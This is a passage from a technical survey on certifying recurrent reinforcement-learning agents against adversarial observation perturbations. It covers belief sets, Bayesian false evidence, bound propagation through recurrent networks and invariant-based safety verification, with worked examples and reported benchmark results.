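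Computing the set exactly isn't practical when states are continuous and have many dimensions, so Sun and Zheng approximate it with predictions from a particle filter recurrent network, which carries many weighted hidden states in parallel and turns each into a guess at the true state. They train the network on episodes in which both the agent and the attacker act at random. The approximation loses the guarantee because the true state may be missing from the guesses.

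In tests, the resulting agent, BP-DQN, had to find gold and avoid a bomb in a continuous gridworld. The table shows average rewards over 10 episodes under attacks of size 0.5. The gradient attack searches for observations that lead to low-scoring actions, the best-action attack makes the best action as unlikely as possible, and the learned attack uses reinforcement learning.

| Agent | No attack | Gradient attack | Best-action attack | Learned attack |
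|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-network | 156.5 | −53 | 98.2 | −35.9 |
| SA-DQN | 20.8 | −100 | −100 | −67.8 |
| WocaR-DQN (another defence) | −63 | −63.2 | −63.2 | −63.2 |
| BP-DQN | 163 | 176 | 114 | 177.2 |

BP-DQN did best in every column, but the comparison overstates its advantage because the two rival defences did badly in this environment even without an attack. Results also varied a lot between episodes. Under the best-action attack, BP-DQN's standard deviation was 114, as large as its average.

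Sun and Zheng also tested the two parts of the method separately under the gradient attack. Pessimism without memory scored −71, memory without pessimism scored 45.7, and the combination scored 176. Both parts seem to matter, though the test may exaggerate how much. For the version without memory, they gave the trained BP-DQN policy random states from around the current reading, instead of training a new agent to work without memory.

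The paper's better-known results come from Atari games and are not evidence about memory, because the defense used there did not use past frames. Adding small errors to pixels produces images that could never occur in the game. In Pong, for example, a white bar that always has a brightness of 236 takes on values from 221 to 251. The defense used a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to turn the current frame back into plausible ones. It kept Pong scores above 18 under attacks that cut SA-DQN's scores to −20 or below.

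All of these results are average rewards, which can be high even if a policy has rare, disastrous failures. *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (2022) points out that methods for improving or certifying robustness have concentrated on total reward, although attacks often threaten a basic property such as safety.

Sun and Zheng also prove a bound on total reward, for a simplified version of their method. The value lost to the attack and to pessimism together is eventually at most

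(1 + γ)/(1 − γ)² · 2εγ · (l_r + l_p·|S|·R_max/(1 − γ))

where l_r and l_p limit how quickly rewards and transition probabilities change from one state to another, |S| is the number of states and R_max is the largest reward. The bound is very loose. Even if transitions don't depend on the state at all (l_p = 0), with γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and l_r = R_max = 1, it allows a loss of 34, although the total reward can't exceed 10. The proof also uses the full set B(ô) at every step, so it gives no credit to memory.

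### False evidence in a probabilistic belief

Unlike a set of possible states, a probabilistic belief records which states are more likely. This helps when observations are noisy, but it also lets an adversary build up false evidence without exceeding its per-step budget.

Suppose the hidden state is either left or right and never changes. Readings average −m if it is left and +m if it is right, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. The log-odds are the logarithm of the probability of right divided by the probability of left. By Bayes' rule, each reading x adds 2m·x to them. If the truth is right, an honest reading adds 2m² on average. An adversary who lowers every reading by ε takes away 2mε, so the average change per step is

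2m·(m − ε)

With m = 1 and ε = 0.1, the attack has little effect, and the log-odds rise by 1.8 per step instead of 2. With m = 0.05 and the same ε, they fall by 0.005 per step. After 10,000 steps they are around −50, which means near-certainty that the state is "left". Without the attack they would be around +50. More observations strengthen the false belief because, on average, they favor the wrong state.

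When ε is at least m, the adversary can shift the readings so that left and right look identical, so no other method could identify the state reliably either. An agent that allowed for the adversary would remain unsure, but the ordinary Bayesian belief becomes certain of the wrong answer.

The belief behaves differently if the hidden state keeps changing. Suppose that it switches sides with probability 0.1 between readings. If the probability of right was b after the last reading, it is now

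0.9·b + 0.1·(1 − b) = 0.1 + 0.8·b

Even complete certainty falls to 0.9 before the next reading, so old evidence, however strong, can contribute at most 2.2 to the new log-odds. This step also shrinks the difference between any two beliefs' log-odds to at most 0.8 of its former size. The next reading then adds the same amount to both. If the adversary can add false evidence of at most c per step, the deviation d_t in the log-odds satisfies

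d_t ≤ 0.8·d_{t-1} + c

and never exceeds 5c. This is the same bound as for the one-number memory with a weight of 0.8. In the example with m = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, c is 0.01, so the attack can move the log-odds by at most 0.05. Honest evidence also fades, however, so the belief stays close to even odds. If the state switches with probability 0.01, the factor is 0.98 and the limit is 50c. If it never switches, the factor is 1 and there is no limit.

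A filter is stable when its belief gradually stops depending on its initial belief. Random changes in the hidden state help make a filter stable because they make old evidence less relevant, but predictable changes don't. In the fixed cycle that Zhao and colleagues studied, for example, false evidence never fades.

Even with a fixed state, one false reading usually does little lasting harm if many informative, unperturbed readings follow. It stays in the log-odds at full weight, but log-odds of 9 and 10 both mean a probability above 0.9998. To do lasting harm, the adversary has to add false evidence as fast as the environment supplies true evidence.

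### When the assumed bound or model is wrong

The guarantee for the set-valued belief depends on the error bound, and a single reading outside the bound can break the guarantee permanently. In the earlier example of the line of cells, the agent assumes that readings are wrong by at most 1. Now suppose the first reading is wrong by 2 and every later reading is exact.

| Step | True cell | Reading | Cells the agent could have reached | Cells the reading allows | Set |
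|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | any | 4, 5, 6 | 4, 5, 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 5, 6, 7 | 3, 4, 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 4, 5, 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 5, 6, 7 | 7 |

From step 2 on, the agent is certain of its position and always wrong by one cell. A memoryless agent would have recovered at step 2, because the cells allowed by the new reading include the true one. A wrong model of motion causes the same problem. If the agent's wheels slip once and it doesn't move, but the model rules this out, the true cell can drop out of the set even when every reading is within the bound.

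Sometimes the agent can detect the failure. If the second reading had been 3, it would have allowed only cells 2, 3 and 4, none of which the agent could have reached under its model. The set of possible cells would then be empty, which proves that an assumption is false. Sun and Zheng's exact update has no step for this case, but an agent could start again from the current reading. It could also use a larger error bound or allow for slipping from the start, but the set would then be larger and its actions more cautious. A probabilistic belief that gives large errors a small but positive probability never rules out the true cell, so accurate readings can eventually correct it.

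Finite-state controllers have a similar weakness. Kraske and colleagues note that designers usually specify the controller's next node only for observations that can occur under the assumed model. If a false observation falls outside that set, the controller has no next node to move to. Their analysis takes a finished policy and calculates how far the observation probabilities can move before the policy's value drops below a chosen threshold. That distance depends on whether the error is fixed for the whole episode or can vary with the history, as an adversary's would.

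A small error bound may also be the wrong description of an attack. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents an attack that generates false observations with a diffusion model. The attack requires each false observation to look like a realistic state, but doesn't require the change to be small. It can therefore alter what the image shows, which small pixel errors rarely do, and the true state may then lie far outside the set that an agent draws around its observation.

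If a designer doesn't know the right model but can list the candidates, the agent can prepare for all of them. *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (2025) gives the example of an agent that has to avoid an obstacle but can't see its own position, only whether there is an obstacle in its row. A policy that is optimal for one obstacle location may do badly for another, so the method looks for a finite-memory policy whose worst result over all the listed models is as good as possible. That worst result is a lower bound on the policy's performance in the real environment if the real environment is on the list.

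## Computing bounds through a recurrent network step by step

To certify an action against perturbations of the whole history, a verifier needs a set that contains every hidden state the adversary could have caused. Most methods for computing such sets come from work on classifiers that assign one label to a sequence, such as a sentence or an image cut into strips. The same calculation works for a policy and a recorded sequence of observations, with actions in place of labels.

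### Unrolling

A recurrent network applies the same update at every step. Unrolling writes out each application as a separate layer, so a run of 20 steps becomes a 20-layer network. Every layer has the same weights and receives a new observation along with the previous layer's output. The verifier can then compute guaranteed ranges layer by layer, as it would for an ordinary network.

A whole-history certificate has to let all the observations vary at once, but some methods for recurrent classifiers vary only one frame (the input at one step) at a time. *RNN-Guard* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2023) proves that robustness to changes in all frames implies robustness to a change in any single frame, but not the reverse. The running-sum memory is a counterexample to the reverse, because it tolerates one large error but not ten small ones.

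### Intervals and linear bounds on a two-step network

Suppose a policy keeps two numbers in memory, both starting at 0, and updates them by

a_t = ReLU(a_{t-1} + x_t)

b_t = ReLU(b_{t-1} + 0.5·x_t + 1)

where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. After two steps the policy computes the score S = a_2 − b_2 + 1.7 and turns left if S is positive. The clean observations are x_1 = 1 and x_2 = 3, which give S = 1.7. The adversary may change each by up to 2, so x_1 can be anything from −1 to 3 and x_2 anything from 1 to 5.

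Interval propagation keeps only a lowest and a highest value for each number:

1. After step 1, a_1 is between 0 and 3, and b_1 is between 0.5 and 2.5.
2. After step 2, a_2 is between 1 and 8, and b_2 is between 2 and 6.
3. The score is therefore between 1 − 6 + 1.7 = −3.3 and 8 − 2 + 1.7 = 7.7.

The range includes negative scores, so there is no certificate. But a score of −3.3 can't occur, because it would need both a_2 = 1, which requires x_2 = 1, and b_2 = 6, which requires x_2 = 5. Intervals lose the information that a_2 and b_2 depend on the same observations.

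Linear bounds keep this information by expressing each number as a function of the observations. In this example, only a_1 needs an approximation, because the input to every other ReLU is always positive. For x_1 between −1 and 3, ReLU(x_1) lies between the lines 0.75·x_1 and 0.75·x_1 + 0.75. Substituting the definitions into the score gives

S = 0.5·x_2 + a_1 − 0.5·x_1 − 0.3

and replacing a_1 with its lower line gives

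S ≥ 0.5·x_2 + 0.25·x_1 − 0.3

The right-hand side is smallest at x_2 = 1 and x_1 = −1, where it equals −0.05. This bound is much better than −3.3 but still not enough. The exact minimum is 0.2, because a_1 − 0.5·x_1 always equals 0.5·|x_1|.

| Method | Range of S when each error is at most 2 | Certifies "left" for errors below |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −3.3 to 7.7 | 0.57 |
| Linear bounds | −0.05 to 3.7 | 1.92 |
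| Exact calculation | 0.2 to 3.7 | 2.4 |

Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *POPQORN*, extended linear bounds to recurrent networks of any length. Their method works as follows:

1. Going forward through the steps, find the range of the input to each nonlinear function.
2. Over that range, enclose the function between two lines.
3. Starting from the final score, substitute backwards until only the observations remain. For an upper bound, use the upper line wherever the number has a positive coefficient and the lower line wherever it has a negative one. For a lower bound, do the opposite.
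4. Find the extreme value of the resulting linear function. This has a simple formula: its value at the clean observations, plus or minus ε times the size of the coefficients at each step.
5. Repeat with larger or smaller ε to find the largest budget that the method can certify.

It also matters whether the scores are subtracted before or after they are bounded. Ko and colleagues compute a range for each class's score and check that the correct class's lowest value is above every other class's highest value. In the example, a_2 + 1.7 would then have a lower bound of 1.95 and b_2 an upper bound of 6, so the check would fail by a wide margin. Bounding the difference directly, as above, lets the shared terms cancel.

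### Bounding planes for LSTM gates

An LSTM multiplies its gates by other values that also depend on the observations. It computes the gates with sigmoid functions and the candidate for the new stored value with a hyperbolic tangent (tanh), so the verifier has to enclose products such as sigmoid(v)·tanh(z). Because the graph of this product is a curved surface over two variables, the verifier encloses it between two planes rather than two lines.

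Ko and colleagues search for each plane by gradient descent, which is slow. On a server with 16 graphics processors, they needed about four hours to compute bounds for 1,000 samples with 4 frames each, and a day for samples with 14 frames.

*Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced a faster verifier called Prover. Its polyhedral bounds are still linear, because a polyhedron has flat sides. For each product, Prover samples points on the surface and solves a small linear program to find the plane that fits most closely while staying below all the sampled points. The surface may still dip below the plane between samples, which would make the certificate invalid, so Prover calculates the largest such dip and lowers the plane by that amount.

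For example, hold the sigmoid at 0.5, which leaves the curve 0.5·tanh(z), and let z run from −1 to 1. If the samples are at −1, 0 and 1, the best line is 0.38·z, which touches the curve at all three. But near z = −0.53, the curve is below the line, at −0.244 compared with −0.203. Lowering the line by 0.041 makes it a valid lower bound. In two dimensions, the point where the surface falls furthest below the plane must be at a corner of the rectangle, on an edge where the slope along the edge is zero, or in the interior where both slopes are zero. Prover solves for these points exactly and checks each one.

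The closest-fitting plane doesn't always give the best final certificate. In the two-step network, 0.5·x_1 is also a valid lower line for ReLU(x_1). It fits less closely than 0.75·x_1, but it gives S ≥ 0.5·x_2 − 0.3, so S is at least 0.2, which is the exact answer. Prover therefore computes five candidate planes for each bound and takes a weighted average, which is valid because every candidate is. It then adjusts the weights by gradient descent to raise the certified difference between the correct class and its rival.

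Ryou and colleagues compared the methods on an LSTM that reads images of handwritten digits in seven strips. When only the first strip could change, Prover took 65 seconds per image with single planes and 348 seconds with weighted planes, while Ko and colleagues' method took 2,160 seconds. Both versions of Prover also certified larger changes than that method did. *STR-Cert* (Shao, Fesser and Kwiatkowska, 2024) later extended polyhedral bounds to systems that read text in photographs, some of which contain an LSTM.

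Combining two loose enclosures can also produce a tighter one. Zonotopes describe each number as a central value plus a weighted sum of shared error terms, so some errors can cancel. Zhang, Du and colleagues intersect a zonotope with plain intervals after each nonlinear function. For an LSTM with 32 units that classifies film reviews, this raised the share of certified reviews from 6.8% to 14.8% in almost the same time. For a GRU of the same size, the share rose only from 17.4% to 17.8%. They attribute the difference to the LSTM having more nonlinear functions.

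### Real deviation and relaxation error

A computed range can widen from step to step for two reasons: the adversary can cause hidden-state deviation, and the bounding method adds slack. This slack includes relaxation error, which comes from replacing a curve with lines or planes. For intervals, it also includes error from losing the dependence between numbers. In the two-step network, the adversary can lower the score by at most 1.5, from 1.7 to 0.2. Linear bounds allow for a fall of 1.75, of which 0.25 is relaxation error. Intervals allow for a fall of 5, of which 3.5 is slack.

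Slack passes through the recurrence in the same way as real deviation. If w_t is the computed width at step t and r_t is the relaxation error added there, then roughly

w_t = K·w_{t-1} + L_o·ε + r_t

where L_o is the update's sensitivity to the observation and K is the factor by which the method stretches the old range. K is often larger than L_h, the update's real sensitivity to its old memory. The error r_t also tends to grow with w_t, because a line fits a long piece of a curve less closely than a short one.

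In extreme cases, the computed range can grow rapidly while the real deviation shrinks toward zero. Suppose the hidden state is a point in the plane, and each step rotates it by 45 degrees and shrinks it by 10%. An initial error of up to 0.1 in each coordinate shrinks to 0.012 after 20 steps. But interval propagation draws an upright square around the rotated square at every step, which multiplies the width by √2 before the shrinking. After 20 steps, the computed bound on the error is 12.4, about a thousand times too large. Linear bounds would be exact here because the update is linear, but with a nonlinear update they would also add some slack at each step.

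A failed certificate doesn't show which of the two caused the failure. An attack can settle some cases, since a successful attack proves that the deviation is real. Zhang, Du and colleagues report both measures for their film-review LSTM, with an adversary who could change every number in the encoding of every word by up to 0.03:

| Training | Correct under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7% | 0.4% |
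| On attacked examples | 62.1% | 0.7% |
| RNN-Guard (trained to keep the bounds tight) | 67.6% | 65.3% |

The true share of robust reviews lies between the two columns. For the ordinary network, 44% of reviews are undecided, meaning a better attack might break them or a tighter verifier might certify them. For the network trained with RNN-Guard, only about 2% are undecided.

Longer sequences give weaker certificates, and slack in the bounds is only part of the reason. Ko and colleagues tested 12 networks on images of digits, and the certified budget generally fell as the number of steps grew. The smallest successful attack generally shrank too, so the longer networks also seem to be more sensitive. For Prover, with every strip perturbed, going from four strips to seven reduced the number of certified images from 91 in 100 to 63, while going from 32 hidden units to 128 raised it to 95. Ryou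 and colleagues attribute the drop to relaxation error that accumulates over the steps, but they didn't measure how much of it came from the networks being less robust.

### Splitting neurons at zero

The linear bound for the two-step network failed because the input to one neuron, a_1, could be negative or positive. A verifier can treat the two cases separately. If x_1 is between 0 and 3, then a_1 = x_1 and S = 0.5·x_2 + 0.5·x_1 − 0.3, which is at least 0.2. If x_1 is between −1 and 0, then a_1 = 0 and S = 0.5·x_2 − 0.5·x_1 − 0.3, which is also at least 0.2. The agent turns left in both cases, so the action is certified.

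The verifier has to keep separate limits on x_1 for each case until the end. If it applied the first formula to the full range from −1 to 3, it would get a minimum of −0.3, which is worse than the bound it had before the split.

Each split can double the number of cases. A network with 64 hidden units has 2,880 places to split over 45 steps, so a verifier can't try them all. Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, split only a few selected neurons:

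1. Compute linear bounds with the method of Ko and colleagues, and stop if they give a certificate.
2. Rank the hidden neurons at every step with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each value contributes to a network's output.
3. Discard those whose input range doesn't cross zero, and keep the top five.
4. Split the earliest of the five, since its relaxation error affects the most later steps, and recompute the bounds from there on.
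5. If either case still fails, split the next neuron, up to a limit of 31 refinements.

They tested plain recurrent networks on the first 50 samples of each dataset. One dataset contained small photographs cut into 8 to 32 steps, and the other contained pen strokes for handwritten digits, with 30 to 45 steps. For each sample, they raised the per-step budget from 0.005 in increments of 0.001 until the linear bounds failed. They then tried splitting at that budget and counted the certificate as recovered if splitting succeeded. The table shows how many certificates were recovered. All 50 samples needed splitting in every setting shown except the first, where 43 did.

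| Data | Steps | ReLU, 16 units | tanh, 16 units | ReLU, 64 units | tanh, 64 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 8 | 24 | 35 | 32 | 30 |
| Photographs | 32 | 18 | 16 | 12 | 4 |
| Pen strokes | 30 | 20 | 30 | 10 | 9 |
| Pen strokes | 45 | 5 | 16 | 3 | 6 |

Within each dataset, every column falls as the number of steps grows. Lin and Hong explain that a fixed number of splits removes a smaller share of the relaxation error when there are more steps. Wider networks usually do worse for the same reason, but there are exceptions. For ReLU networks on 8-step photographs, the number recovered was 24 with 16 units, 33 with 32, 32 with 64 and 25 with 128.

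Each recovered certificate shows that splitting increased the budget by at least one increment of 0.001, but not how much further it could have increased it. The counts also don't show which networks are more robust, because the linear bounds failed at different budgets for different samples.

A tanh or sigmoid function is still curved after a split, and zero isn't always the best place to divide it. For LSTMs, Lin and Hong therefore split at the point that minimizes the total area between the upper and lower lines. They tested this on digit images, using sequences of only 1 to 7 steps and networks of 4 to 32 hidden units. Across all four network sizes, splitting recovered 112 of 176 failed certificates at two steps, 89 of 200 at four and 42 of 200 at seven.

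### Branch-and-bound for general nonlinear functions

Branch-and-bound continues this splitting systematically. The verifier keeps a list of undecided cases, splits one, removes the parts it can certify, and stops when the list is empty or time runs out. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extended this from ReLU networks to networks with almost any nonlinear function, including the products in an LSTM.

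Before verification, their method computes good splitting points for many possible ranges and stores them in a table. This took 761 seconds for an LSTM but is needed only once per network. The method chooses which number to split by estimating how much each split would improve the final bound, using linear bounds saved from the first pass. It also adds each case's limits to the final bound as constraints, which prevents the kind of loss described above for x_1.

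Shi and colleagues tested the method on the seven-strip LSTM from the Prover experiments. Out of 100 images, Prover certified 63. Linear bounds with optimised slopes certified 82 without splitting, and branch-and-bound raised this to 84. An attack succeeded on 2 images. Of Prover's 37 failures, at least 21 were therefore due to slack in its bounds, 2 were real, and up to 14 remain undecided.

Branch-and-bound left more cases undecided on LSTMs that read each colour photograph in only four steps. Shi and colleagues kept only images that simple linear bounds couldn't certify and an attack couldn't break. With 300 seconds per image, branch-and-bound certified 20 of 100 images for a network with 32 units and 14 of 100 for one with 64, leaving the rest undecided.

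### One sensitivity bound for every history

The methods so far start from a particular clean sequence, so each new history needs a new calculation. A Lipschitz constant L covers all of them at once. For a network that has been unrolled for N steps, it guarantees that

‖y′ − y‖ ≤ L·√(‖h_0′ − h_0‖² + ‖x_1′ − x_1‖² + … + ‖x_N′ − x_N‖²)

where y is the final output and the primes mark the perturbed values. If y contains one score per action and the adversary has a total budget of B, the chosen action can't change as long as its score leads the next one by more than √2·L·B.

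Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*, compute such a constant for plain tanh networks. The slope of tanh is between 0 and 1, so when a neuron's input changes, its output changes in the same direction and by no more than the input did. They write this as a quadratic inequality for each neuron at each step, then look for the smallest L for which some weighted sum of these inequalities implies the guarantee. This search is a semidefinite program, a convex optimisation problem that standard solvers can handle.

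They trained 100 networks to predict water levels in three connected tanks and computed a certified upper bound on L for sequences of 1 to 100 steps. They also used gradient search to find the pair of inputs with the largest ratio of output change to input change, which gives a lower limit on the true L. On average, the certified bound was less than 1% above this limit for one step and about 30% above it for long sequences, so it overestimated the true L by at most about that much. Testing ten million random pairs instead gave a much lower estimate, which would have made the networks look safer than they are.

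These networks were easier to certify than most because their training kept the norm of the recurrent weight matrix below 1. For a tanh network, this guarantees contraction, so real deviations fade over time, though slack in the bounds can still build up. The test doesn't show how tight the bounds would be for an agent that has to remember something for 100 steps.

The formula also allows for an error in the initial hidden state h_0. Hamelbeck and Schiffer included this term for controllers that restart their model frequently, where errors at the start don't have time to fade. It could also represent an agent whose memory is already wrong when the certified stretch begins.

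The constant suits a total budget better than a per-step one. Consider the one-number memory h_t = 0.5·h_{t-1} + x_t, for which L is about 1.15. If each of 100 observations can be off by 0.1, the errors have a combined size of √100 × 0.1 = 1, so the bound on the deviation in h_t is about 1.15, while the true maximum is 0.2. The bound keeps growing with the square root of the number of steps, but the true maximum soon levels off.

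### Training networks to be easier to certify

During training, RNN-Guard computes the set of outputs the network could produce under attack and penalises the worst one. This raised the certified share for the film-review LSTM to 65.3%. Two earlier methods that certify against changes to one frame at a time produced networks with certified shares below 1% when every frame could change.

The main drawback is training time. One pass through the film reviews took 3,487 seconds, compared with 9.4 seconds for ordinary training. On a larger set of business reviews, a pass took almost 13 hours instead of 140 seconds. Accuracy on unperturbed text also fell, from 75.2% to 73.9% for the film reviews and from 79.8% to 72.4% for the business reviews.

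Similar training methods exist for Q-networks, such as the interval method of Oikarinen and colleagues. A limited search found no certified training method of this kind for recurrent policies. RNN-Guard is the closest, but it trains classifiers rather than policies.

### From short sequences to control episodes

Researchers have tested these methods on sequences much shorter than a typical control episode.

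| Work | Type of network | Longest sequence reported |
|---|---|---|
| Ko and colleagues | LSTM | 14 steps |
| Ryou and colleagues | LSTM for spoken digits | 14.7 steps on average |
| Shi and colleagues | LSTM | 7 steps |
| Lin and Hong | LSTM | 7 steps |
| Lin and Hong | Plain recurrent network | 45 steps |
| Hamelbeck and Schiffer | Plain recurrent network, trained to be stable | 100 steps |

Episode length is a bigger obstacle than network size. The LSTM agents that Zhang and colleagues attacked in 2021 had 64 units, and Ryou and colleagues certified some inputs for a motion-sensor classifier with four LSTM layers of 256 units each. But an episode of HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot, normally lasts 1,000 steps, and an LSTM has three products to enclose per unit at every step. A 64-unit agent would therefore have 192,000 products to enclose, compared with 672 for the seven-strip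 digit classifier with 32 units. The backward substitution also has to start again from each step to find the ranges there, so the computation grows roughly with the square of the length. And a policy needs a certificate for its action at every step, whereas a classifier needs one only for its final answer.

For some networks, the verifier could start partway through the episode. In a plain tanh network, every number in the hidden state is between −1 and 1. To certify the action at step 1,000, a verifier could assume that the hidden state at step 980 was anywhere in that range and unroll only the last 20 steps. The certificate would then hold whatever happened earlier. (Hamelbeck and Schiffer start from the same full range in one version of their method.) Starting partway can only work if the action depends on recent observations and most of the old state's effect fades within 20 steps. The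 approach would need changes for an LSTM, whose stored value has no such fixed limit.

Even a verifier that could handle 1,000 steps would only cover a fixed sequence of observations. A wrong action can change everything the agent observes afterwards, whereas a wrong label in these benchmarks has no effect on the next frame.

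## Verifying a recurrent agent together with its environment

A whole-history certificate requires every action to stay the same under attack. Agents with continuous actions, such as a steering angle, rarely meet that requirement because almost any false reading changes the angle slightly. Such an agent may still be safe if its later steering corrects the error. To prove this, a verifier has to model the environment as well as the network, since every changed action changes what the agent observes next.

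### Pairs of environment state and hidden state

Suppose a car is s_t metres from the centre of its lane. It averages its latest reading with its memory and steers back by the result:

h_t = 0.5·h_{t-1} + 0.5·(s_t + δ_t)

s_{t+1} = s_t − h_t

The car starts in the centre with its memory at 0, and an adversary can change each reading by up to 0.1. If a verifier keeps one range for the position and another for the memory, even the tightest such ranges widen by 0.05 in each direction at every step. After 100 steps they allow the car to be 5 metres from the centre, though it actually never gets further than 0.17 metres. The separate ranges include combinations that never occur, such as a car 5 metres to the right with a memory of 5 metres to the left. The two average to zero, so the car wouldn't steer back.

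The verifier therefore has to bound the set of pairs (s, h) that can occur together. If P_t is this set at step t, the next one is

P_{t+1} = { (s′, h′) : h′ = f(h, ô) and s′ ∈ τ(s, π(h′)), for some (s, h) in P_t and some ô with ‖ô − o(s)‖ ≤ ε }

Here o(s) is the true observation, π(h′) is the agent's action, and τ(s, u) is the set of states the environment can move to from s after action u. If none of these sets up to step T contains a pair with an unsafe s, the agent is safe for T steps whatever the adversary does. Unlike the sets of hidden states built around a recorded run, these sets still apply after an action changes, because they include the consequences of every action the adversary could cause.

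Most verifiers for recurrent agents let the starting state or the environment's moves vary but assume that the agent's observations are exact, which effectively sets ε to zero.

### Unrolling the loop for a fixed number of steps

Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, converted a recurrent ReLU agent into a feedforward network that is equivalent for a fixed number of steps. They then checked properties written in a simplified temporal logic, a language for stating that a condition must hold always, eventually or until something else happens.

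This kind of check can be exact because a verifier can encode each ReLU without relaxation, using linear inequalities and a binary variable for the sign of its input. A mixed-integer linear programming solver then searches for a run that violates the property. If no such run exists, the property holds.

The converted network grows quickly with the number of steps. *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2023) encodes the recurrent network directly instead. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) adds bound propagation through both the network and the environment. If the computed range of a ReLU's input doesn't cross zero, the solver no longer needs a 0-or-1 variable for that ReLU. The paper also extends the method to several agents and to all of linear temporal logic.

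A small example from their paper shows why the solver is still necessary. A network with two inputs between 0 and 1 updates its memory by

z_t = ReLU( ReLU(x_2 − x_1) − ReLU(x_1 + x_2) + z_{t-1} ), with z_0 = 0

The first inner term is never larger than the second, so z_t is always 0, and the exact encoding finds this value. Interval propagation does not track the relation between the two terms, so its upper bound on z_t grows by 1 per step and reaches 3 after three steps.

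Hosseini and colleagues compared the three methods on Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing in wind. The policy had two recurrent layers of 32 units and observed the lander's position, its angle and whether each leg touched the ground, but not its speed. The table gives the time in seconds each method took to decide whether the lander's tilt is guaranteed to be below 6 degrees at a given step.

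| Step | Feedforward conversion (2019) | Direct encoding (2023) | Direct encoding with bound propagation (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 5.8 | under 0.1 |
| 3 | 414 | 26 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 8,649 | 78 | 50 |
| 7 | over 10,000 | 148 | 101 |
| 10 | over 10,000 | 1,392 | 396 |

The paper describes its speedup over the 2023 method at longer horizons as about an order of magnitude, but its run times at ten steps show a factor of 3.5 to 4 for this tilt limit and two others. The speedup is much larger only for the checks at steps 1 to 3 that bound propagation could settle by itself.

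Ten steps cover only a small part of a landing. The number of binary variables grows in proportion to the number of steps, but each added variable can double the solver's work. In another test, the run time grew almost exponentially over nine steps with two or four agents, each with two layers of 8 units.

The guarantee also depends on the model of the environment. The simulated physics contains sines and cosines, which Hosseini and colleagues replaced with piecewise-linear approximations. A proof about the approximation applies to the original equations only if the verifier counts the approximation error as extra uncertainty.

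In this framework the starting state and the environment's moves can be uncertain, but the observations are exact. An observation adversary could be included without any new theory. The verifier could make the perturbation δ part of the environment's state, let it take any value between −ε and ε at each step, and define the observation as o(s) + δ. It could also handle a total budget that limits the sum of the absolute perturbations, by tracking the remaining budget as another state variable. These additions would give the solver more unknowns at every step, and Hosseini and colleagues report no such test.

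### Invariants: one check for every horizon

An invariant is a set that contains the starting point and that no step can leave. It gives a short proof of the earlier bound of 0.5 for the memory

h_t = 0.8·h_{t-1} + x_t, with h_0 = 0

where every input lies between −0.1 and 0.1. If h_{t-1} is between −0.5 and 0.5, then h_t is at most 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.5 and at least −0.5. The interval [−0.5, 0.5] therefore maps into itself. Since the memory starts inside it, the bound holds at step 10, step 1,000 and every other step, and one calculation is enough to prove it.

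A narrower symmetric interval doesn't work because the memory can leave it. For example, the memory can go from 0.4 to 0.42, which is outside [-0.4, 0.4]. For the running sum h_t = h_{t-1} + x_t, no bounded interval works, because adding an input of 0.1 to the largest value in the interval always gives a value outside it.

The car in its lane needs an invariant for pairs (h, s). No rectangle works, because its half-width in h would have to exceed its half-width in s by at least 0.1, and vice versa. A circle of radius 0.25 does work. Without an attack, each step rotates the pair by 45 degrees and multiplies its distance from the origin by 0.71. A reading error of 0.1 then moves the pair by at most 0.071, so a pair at distance 0.25 ends up at most 0.177 + 0.071 = 0.248 from the origin. The car therefore stays within 0.25 metres of the centre forever, even if the adversary changes every reading.

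*Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) applied this idea to a recurrent network without an environment. Its tool, RnnVerify, infers invariants that turn the recurrent problem into non-recurrent ones, so it doesn't have to unroll the network. A prototype was orders of magnitude faster than the best earlier method. But the check can be inconclusive, because an invariant may include hidden states that the network never reaches. A range of inputs can represent perturbed observations in this setting, but the network's actions don't affect its later inputs.

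Hosseini and colleagues look for invariants of the whole loop in two ways. One search starts from the initial pairs and adds everything reachable in one step, two steps and so on, until a step adds nothing new. The search can run forever even when an invariant exists. For the memory with weight 0.8, the reachable range grows from ±0.1 to ±0.18 to ±0.244, and approaches ±0.5 without reaching it.

The other search starts from the set of all possible pairs and shrinks it by applying the loop repeatedly. If the same memory could start anywhere between −10 and 10, it would be within ±0.92 after 14 steps. To prove that the memory always stays below 1, a verifier then only has to check the first 14 steps separately. This search works when the effect of the starting point fades as the loop runs, so it fails for the running sum.

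Both searches were tested on the pole-balancing task, with agents that could see the cart's position and the pole's angle but not their speeds. The property to verify was that the pole never tilts beyond a given angle and the cart never moves more than 1 unit from the centre.

- The policy with two layers of 16 units passed for all four angles tested, in under 12 seconds each.
- The policy with one layer of 16 units failed for all four, in under 3 seconds each.
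- With one layer of 32 units, run times ranged from 41 seconds to more than the limit of 10,000 seconds.

Such uneven results are to be expected, because Hosseini and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide every property without a time limit.

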